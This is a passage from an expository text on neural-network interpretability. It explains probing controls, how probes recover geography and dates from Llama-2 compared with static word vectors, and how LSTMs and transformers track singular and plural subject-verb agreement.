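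| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than a probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network learned in training.

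Low selectivity can mean that a probe is too powerful, or just that word identity is easy to read from the vectors. The middle column shows that accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe, since it varies by more than ten points across the three rows even though the probe is the same. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection to selectivity based on its own method, which scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. The method was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted another of the paper's tests.

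High selectivity rules out memorised word labels as the full explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still use other shortcuts. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, for instance, so a probe could label adverbs by the ending "-ly". High selectivity alone therefore doesn't show that the representation encodes the property itself, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it to indicate this.

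### Splitting the words

A probe can only learn the random labels of words that occur in its training data. Hewitt and Liang point out that this limits accuracy on the control task. If 95% of the test text consists of words from the training text, no probe can get much more than 95% right. If the two texts share no words, accuracy on the random labels drops to chance, and memorising words doesn't help with the real labels either. Splitting the vocabulary between training and test therefore removes the memorisation shortcut, while selectivity only measures it.

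Anything a probe could memorise, which isn't always a word, must stay on one side of the split between training and test data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) kept all the New York buildings of one complex on the same side. They also divided songs, films and books by creator, because a probe that has learned when one Stephen King novel came out can guess the date of the next. For some properties, a clean split is impractical and a control task is the better check. English has few words like "the" and "a", for example, so holding out half of them for testing leaves the probe little to learn from.

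A control works best when it imitates the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled-label control.

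When the property is a number, such as a coordinate, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports how much smaller the probe's error is with the real values than its average error with the shuffled ones.

### Testing how a network does arithmetic

A probe can also test *how* a network computes an answer, if rival explanations predict different intermediate values. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained recurrent networks on nested sums written as words, such as "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )". Their best network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with only 15 hidden units. A GRU is similar to an LSTM but has no separate cell state.

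They considered two strategies. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, storing the unfinished outer results for later. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. The strategies agree on the answer but not on the way there:

| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive value | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
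| Cumulative value | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

The cumulative total goes from 3 to 6 because subtracting (2 − 3) means adding the 3.

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activity of the 15 units. Two changed sharply whenever the network should have switched from adding to subtracting, but the output layer hardly used one of them, and the researchers couldn't tell from the plots what either was for. They then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's values from the hidden state after every word. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, more than in any training expression, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's values and 0.52 with the recursive strategy's. A probe for whether the network should be adding or subtracting was 93% accurate.

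Comparing two hypotheses is more informative than a single high score, because both probes used the same states and had the same capacity. Still, the cumulative strategy only approximates what the network computes. Its probe did badly when the brackets piled up on the right, as in "( 1 + ( 2 + ( 3 + 4 ) ) )", although such expressions are not especially hard to compute with that strategy. The decoded values also changed gradually where the strategy predicts jumps. A linear probe could also have missed recursive values if the network stored them in a nonlinear form.

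### Comparing networks over the course of training

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, studied when a network learns each kind of category. They trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million words of Wikipedia for 50 passes and examined it after each one. Probes for parts of speech, meaning and topic gave nearly the same results throughout training, even though the model's predictions and internal vectors kept changing.

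They therefore compared the model with separate LSTMs, called taggers, that they had trained to predict the next word's category. The method, SVCCA, has two steps. It reduces each network's states to the directions that hold 99% of the variance, then looks for a direction $w$ in one network and $v$ in the other for which

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(w\cdot a_t,\ v\cdot b_t\big)$$

is as high as possible, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two networks' states at the same word. Further pairs of directions follow. The comparison ignores rotation and stretching, so two networks can match even if none of their individual units do.

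Two copies of the language model with different random starting weights scored only about 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match, so 0.64 is a realistic maximum. For a lower bound, Saphra and Lopez used taggers trained on shuffled labels. Scores against these taggers were above zero because the networks still processed the same text.

In the recurrent layers, the model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger, and this similarity appeared early. Similarity to the topic tagger developed last. It was at first lower than similarity to a tagger trained on shuffled topics, but rose during training. Part of speech depends mostly on nearby words, while the content words that indicate a topic may be far back. The model's word vectors became less similar to those of the taggers, as if all the networks first learned the same easy regularities and then specialised.

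Saphra and Lopez conclude that probes are ineffective for studying learning over time. But their probes had a hidden layer, and Hewitt and Liang later found that kind to be the least selective. The flat scores may also be correct. Parts of speech could be easy to decode after the first pass through 227 million words, even while the network keeps changing how it stores them.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

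Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other lists, through the Llama-2 language models and saved the vector at the last token of each name. They then used ridge regression, a linear probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude or each figure's year of death from these vectors. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In the largest model, the linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for figures, and a nonlinear probe raised these by less than 0.02. Locations within New York were much harder to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.36 for schools, bridges and other local sites.

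They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", an organised representation of the world rather than a large collection of statistical associations. They also raised a serious objection. If the model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could predict latitude quite well by giving the feature for France a weight of 46 and the one for Norway a weight of 62. The probe would then have learned the map from the correct answers and stored it in its own weights, while the model would contain only a list of countries.

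Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out. Leaving out a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

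### The same test with static vectors

According to Barenholtz, the earlier study *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found BERT and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark had discounted that study because its largest model had 345 million parameters, while theirs had 70 billion.

Barenholtz therefore ran the test on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, with the same training and test split. He represented each name by the average of the static vectors for its words. These vectors can roughly encode where places are because the names of nearby places tend to occur in similar contexts.

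| Vectors | $R^2$ for places | $R^2$ for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| FastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.84 |

So static vectors explain about half the variance without any processing of the name. Some of the words behind this result are not about geography. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places were closer to American universities such as "Purdue".

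Llama-2 is clearly better, and the difference comes from how its layers process a name. Averaging its input vectors over all the tokens in the name gave an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors.

### Inside a country and inside a century

Barenholtz argues that most of the extra accuracy comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average latitude of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude. For year of death, knowing the century gives an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00. A real map should also order places within a country, so he subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. He did the same with centuries.

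The correlations were low for every set of vectors, but a low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what a good map would score. A simple model gives an estimate. If the predictions follow the true values with equally large random errors everywhere, and a share $s$ of the total variance lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{R^2 s}{R^2 s+1-R^2}}$$

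By Barenholtz's figures, $s$ is 0.004 for centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries.

| Vectors | Within centuries: measured | expected | Latitude within countries: measured | expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The low correlations for dates don't count against a continuous timeline, because a blurry one would produce the same values. Half of Llama-2's predictions miss by more than 95 years, so it could hardly order people who died in the same century. For places, the measured values are lower than the estimate, which supports Barenholtz's view that the probes mainly sort places by country.

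Another of his experiments is more favourable to Llama-2. He removed everything from its vectors that a place's country could predict linearly and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe was useless for predicting absolute position, but its correlation with latitude within countries was 0.55, higher than the original probe's. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. Llama-2's vectors therefore contain a good deal of local geography that the original probe hadn't used and that can't be predicted linearly from static vectors.

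Probes trained on either kind of vector failed to predict locations on a new continent. When Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, every $R^2$ was negative, including −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2. Leaving out a block of several centuries again gave a negative $R^2$ for the static word vectors, but 0.19 for Llama-2.

### Vectors for a particular person or place

Averaging word vectors can mix in information about a different place or person with the same name. The average for "Paris, Texas" includes the vector for "Paris", which mostly reflects the French capital. To avoid this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, and therefore for each place or person. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with.

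| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on places, and their $R^2$ on dates is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. However, Pythia's median error on places is half as large, so it usually locates a name much more accurately but must make some very large errors, which $R^2$ penalises heavily.

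The article vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or figure, which a language model has to identify from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists of places. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have such a vector, and these items were easier for the language models too. Barenholtz therefore presents the result as proof that fixed associations *can* support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison of the two systems.

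### Pain and emotion

The same comparison applies to claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from similar sentences without it. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so guessing would give 0.5. On the main set of sentences, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Averaged static vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the same sentences, but only 0.66 to 0.71 at separating pain from intense positive experiences.

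For emotion, Barenholtz used stories written by a language model that was told never to name the character's feeling. Static vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. The stories could still contain words related to the feeling, such as "funeral" in a story about grief. The original stories, from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't public, so he used stories from a smaller replication, and the result doesn't show how static vectors and Claude would compare on the same text.

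### What each side can claim

Gurnee and Tegmark can still claim that a probe recovers the locations of places much more precisely from Llama-2 than from static vectors, and that this precision comes from the model's layers and not just its input vectors. Their probe scores alone no longer support the contrast between a world model and a collection of statistics, because static vectors, which are such a collection, reach more than half of Llama-2's score. Barenholtz's result sets a baseline for probe scores, but as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a map. He also tested no transformer larger than the 7-billion-parameter version.

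Two other papers look for time and place with different methods. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves rather than a straight timeline to Llama-2's vectors for dated songs, films and books, and tests them on half of the items. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) build a time axis from the difference between the vectors of early and late texts, then rank other texts along it. They agree with Gurnee and Tegmark's interpretation. As a control, they build the axis from randomly chosen texts, which can show that the ordering isn't an accident of having many dimensions but can't rule out vocabulary as the cause, since presidential speeches from the same years mention the same wars and crises.

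Barenholtz recommends reporting static vectors' scores alongside any probe result, and testing cases where the words point to the wrong answer. An example would be a town called "New Bergen" in a warm country. If the decoded latitude matched the town's real location rather than its Norwegian name, word associations would be a less likely explanation for the result.

Comparing probe scores cannot show whether a model *uses* its map. Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence on this from single neurons. Fixing the value of one time-sensitive neuron in Llama-2 changed which decade the model predicted for a famous song, film or book. Evidence of this kind requires intervening in the network. Barenholtz's comparison cannot provide it, because static vectors have no behaviour to change.

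## Testing how a network tracks singular and plural

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb, has the opposite number from the subject, and sometimes leads people to write the wrong verb form. Agreement suits causal tests well because the verb can only be singular or plural, grammar determines which is correct, and changing one word, such as "keys" to "key", reverses the correct answer.

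### How errors grow with intervening nouns

For *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs. An LSTM with only 50 hidden units read the words before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They trained it on 9% of the sentences and kept 90% for testing, so the test would include plenty of rare constructions.

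The network was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but most sentences are easy. A version that received only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2%. The difference is much larger in hard sentences. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network was wrong about 6% of the time and the nouns-only version 46%. With four attractors, the error rates were 17.6% and up to 84%. The full network had evidently learned to rely heavily on words such as "of" and "that". When the attractor was in a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word like "that" and 25% if it didn't, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

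These networks learned from examples labelled with the verb's number. Linzen and colleagues also tried less direct kinds of training:

| Training task | Errors, all sentences |
|---|---|
| Predict the verb's number | 0.83% |
| Same, with the verb's singular form given | 0.80% |
| Judge whether a whole sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| Predict the next word | 6.78% |

With several attractors, the language model in the last row did worse than chance, so the attractors were making it favor the wrong form. A much larger language model from Google, with 8,192 units per layer, still made errors in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the smaller model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks can't learn agreement just by predicting words and need more direct training.

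They also plotted the hidden units of the network trained to predict number. One unit kept the number of "toys" through "the toys of the boy" but switched to the number of "boy" in "the toys that the boy". In longer sentences, it gradually stopped tracking the clause. The plots suggested that single units could track number, but the researchers didn't intervene on any of them.

### Nonsense sentences in four languages

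A network can sometimes choose the right verb form without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may choose "bark" because it has learned that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To rule this out, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form (*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, 2018). "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine such versions of each original sentence, and at least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

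They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in four languages, with no information about number. The table shows how often the models gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one:

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Nonsense, LSTM limited to five words | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
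| Nonsense, always choosing the commoner form | 54.1% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 54.0% |

Native speakers of Italian took the same test online and scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences. The LSTM was less than three points behind on both. People also scored about six points lower on the nonsense sentences, so the LSTM's similar drop doesn't show that it was relying on meaning instead of grammar.

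The English scores are the least reliable because there were only 41 original sentences, and some were ambiguous. For instance, both "need" and "needs" are acceptable after "if you have any questions or". But Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English model on Linzen's sentences. It did far better than Google's model and nearly as well as a network trained directly on grammatical number, so word prediction can teach agreement. The researchers credit careful tuning but did not establish which difference between the models mattered.

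### Reading the number and correcting it

The English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released has two layers of 650 units and became the standard model for later studies. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's states and gates at each word. The second layer's cell state was the most informative. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the words of a sentence, was 91% when the network later chose the right verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one.

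Next, they trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. The probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked well at one another's positions. The network therefore seems to encode number in one form at the subject and in a more stable form afterwards. Someone who trained a probe only at the subject could mistake this change for the network forgetting the number.

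In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, it had encoded the subject's number poorly from the start. The probes were less accurate from the subject onwards, even before any attractor had appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor.

This suggested where to intervene. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network just after the subject, applied the probes to its hidden and cell states, and compared the predictions with the true number. They then moved each state $h$ a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error $E$, and let the network read on:

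$$h'=h-0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

For a logistic probe with weights $w$ and cross-entropy loss, the step moves the state by $-0.5\,(p-y)\,w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "plural" and $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. If the subject is singular and the predicted probability of "plural" is 0.8, the state moves by $-0.4w$. If the probability is only 0.1, the state moves by $-0.05w$.

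The correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences (32 to 35 out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones (261 to 279 out of 369). The nonsense result is stronger evidence because it covers more sentences. The correction had an effect that lasted until the verb, and it also changed the gates, which the researchers hadn't modified directly.

The method requires the right answer, so it can't improve the network on new text. But it shows that later steps of the computation respond to the direction the probe found. Belinkov and Glass criticised the study for not reporting the effect on the model's overall quality. Giulianelli and colleagues say that word prediction on a small set of sentences hardly changed, but they give figures for only one sentence, which begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the correction, the network rated "suggest" slightly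 more likely than "suggests". Afterwards it rated "suggests" clearly more likely, and its scores for the words in between hardly changed.

### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that store grammatical number. Using the same network, they fixed the activation of each of its 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and retested the network on artificial sentences. They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

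Two units in the second layer, numbers 776 and 988, stood out. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | – | – |
| the boys | 100% | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

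Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Disabling any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance.

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on Linzen's natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only natural text would have missed unit 988.

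### How the gates store and release the number

An LSTM cell can hold a number over distance if its gates change at the right words. The following invented values show how a singular unit could process "the boy near the cars". The cell starts at 0.3, and each new value is the forget gate times the old value plus the input gate times the candidate:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell |
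|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.9 | −0.78 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.73 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.69 |

At "boy", the unit discards its old content and stores "singular" as a negative value. The forget gate then stays open, which preserves that value, while the input gate stays nearly closed. At "cars", the candidate value is strongly plural, but the input gate lets little of it into the cell. If the gates had repeated their settings from "boy", the cell would have ended at 0.74 and lost the subject's number.

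The next word is the verb, so the output gate now opens to 0.95, giving a hidden value of 0.95·tanh(−0.69), or about −0.57. If the unit's weight is −2 to "greets" and 2 to "greet", the unit adds 1.14 to the score for "greets" and subtracts 1.14 from the score for "greet".

Lakretz and colleagues found this pattern in both units, including the negative coding and the weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verbs. They also found that the input gates stayed slightly open for one word after the subject, and suggest that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

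The gates need a signal that the subject's phrase has ended. To look for this signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict how many phrases are still incomplete at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count is 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". They chose sentences in which the count didn't simply follow word position, and the model reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on new data. A small group of units had unusually large weights in the model. In most of the tests with an attractor, removing this group reduced accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size did.

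One of these, unit 1150, rose in activity from the subject to the verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Its weights to the number units' forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their input gates were 16 and 7 below. When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut.

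This evidence comes from the weights, so it is less direct than the evidence from ablating units 776 and 988. The natural next test would be to remove unit 1150 alone and check whether the gates of the number units then fail, but Lakretz and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Number information in the other units

The network still got "the boy greets" right without either number unit, so it must have had another source of information. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units at that word, then applied it to later words. The model stayed accurate for several words, but at an attractor its AUC fell almost to zero, whereas guessing would give 0.5. It ranked nearly every sentence the wrong way round because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

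Ten units in the second layer behaved like this and also had separate weights for singular and plural verbs. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The network therefore has a short-range system that tracks the number of the most recent noun, as well as the two long-range units that store the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that interference from the short-range units may cause many of the errors, since the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form.

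### More networks and a prediction about nested clauses

The two units in the English network could have been an accident of training. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), examined 20 Italian LSTMs. The team had trained 19 of them, each from different random starting weights. Removing fewer than four units brought every network down to chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit had the gate pattern described above. Seven networks used a single unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Grammatical gender also depended on very few units.

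With so few long-range units, the network should quickly run out of room to store number. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it has to store the number of "boy" until "knows" while also storing the number of "farmer" until "watches". If the long-range units already hold the number of "boy", only the short-range units are left for "farmer", and "fathers" overwrites them. The network should therefore fail on "watches", even though "knows" is further from its subject.

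In Italian sentences of this kind, the network's accuracy on the inner verb was below chance, as predicted. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but stayed above chance. The network's failure strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because a simple effect of distance would have made the outer verb harder. These results are much weaker evidence that people use a similar mechanism, since other memory limits could produce the same errors.

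### What ablation leaves open

As with erasing words one at a time, ablating single units can make an important unit look unnecessary because others compensate for it. The network's perfect score on "the boys" without unit 776 shows that the short-range units are sufficient there, but unit 776 may still be active. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that differ only in their random seed. Blocking the attention link between subject and verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of them. Another also used the first layer, and it failed completely only when both links were blocked. The Italian study removed groups of units, but it chose them by their individual effects, which could miss two units that compensate for each other.

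Removing a part can also cause the opposite problem, harming everything the network does. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) left the first layer's neurons at the subject out of their analysis of a transformer because removing them was "globally destructive". Researchers can guard against this problem by comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of units, or by measuring how well the network still predicts words unrelated to agreement.

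Setting a unit to zero may also create a state that never occurs in normal use, or one that already has a meaning. For example, if a singular unit is strongly negative after "boy" and near zero after "boys", setting it to zero gives it the value it would have after a plural subject, rather than a neutral one. Replacing the activation with its average is usually less extreme. Copying it from a matching sentence with the opposite number gives a value that the network produces in normal use, though that value may not fit the rest of the state.

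An intervention can produce the expected verb through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for this by adding pathways to models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, then repeating each intervention with those pathways switched off. If the intervention changes the verb only when they are on, it depended on an added pathway and isn't evidence of how the model ordinarily chooses the verb.

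### Agreement in transformers

A transformer doesn't have to carry the subject's number through every word, because attention lets the position just before the verb retrieve information directly from the subject. Yao and colleagues traced this route in Pythia-1B, a transformer with 16 layers. They measured the agreement gap $G$, the average log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. For phrases such as "the key to the cabinet", it was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. They then scored a set of components by two interventions:

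$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{average}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

$G_{\text{average}}$ is the gap after replacing the components' activations with their averages, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after replacing them with the activations from the sentence with the other subject. $G_{\text{opposite}}$ is the gap when the whole sentence is changed but the original verb form still counts as right, and it equals −3.48.

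Eighteen neurons and one attention head, a part of a layer that retrieves information from other positions, accounted for most of the effect. Averaging them reduced the gap to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%, and swapping them moved it to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. The attention head carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, and a single direction in its output produces nearly all of its effect. The other eight neurons then raise or lower the scores of the verb forms. The same components also controlled agreement in relative clauses and in Wikipedia sentences.

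Yao and colleagues selected these components partly by hand and don't claim that they are the complete mechanism. A second head carries a weaker signal, much like the LSTM's short-range units. The most important heads also changed during training. Pythia-1B reached 99% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 contributed most. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The leading heads also changed in ten smaller models, so an ablation result applies only to the stage of training tested.

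Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for number in a smaller model, Pythia-70M. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. Features for "singular" had less effect. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the plural-detecting neurons in Pythia-1B and the Italian LSTMs' drift towards singular verbs as they lost units. The English LSTM, however, has a separate unit for singular subjects. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features on plural nouns that made no difference to the verb, another case where information is present but not used.

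Larger models may have an equally simple signal. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests a single agreement direction in six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It reverses the hidden state along that direction while the model generates text, but only when the next word is likely to be "is", "are", "was" or "were". This restriction reduces the damage to words that don't depend on agreement.

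Transformers therefore resemble the LSTM in using a few components, and often a single direction, to track number, but they store it differently. An LSTM cell must preserve the subject's number through every word before the verb, while a transformer can keep each subject's number at that subject's position. There is therefore no obvious reason why storing an outer subject's number should prevent a transformer from storing an inner one's. The attention head still has to retrieve information from the right noun, and the errors that remained in Pythia-1B at the end of training were in sentences with attractors.
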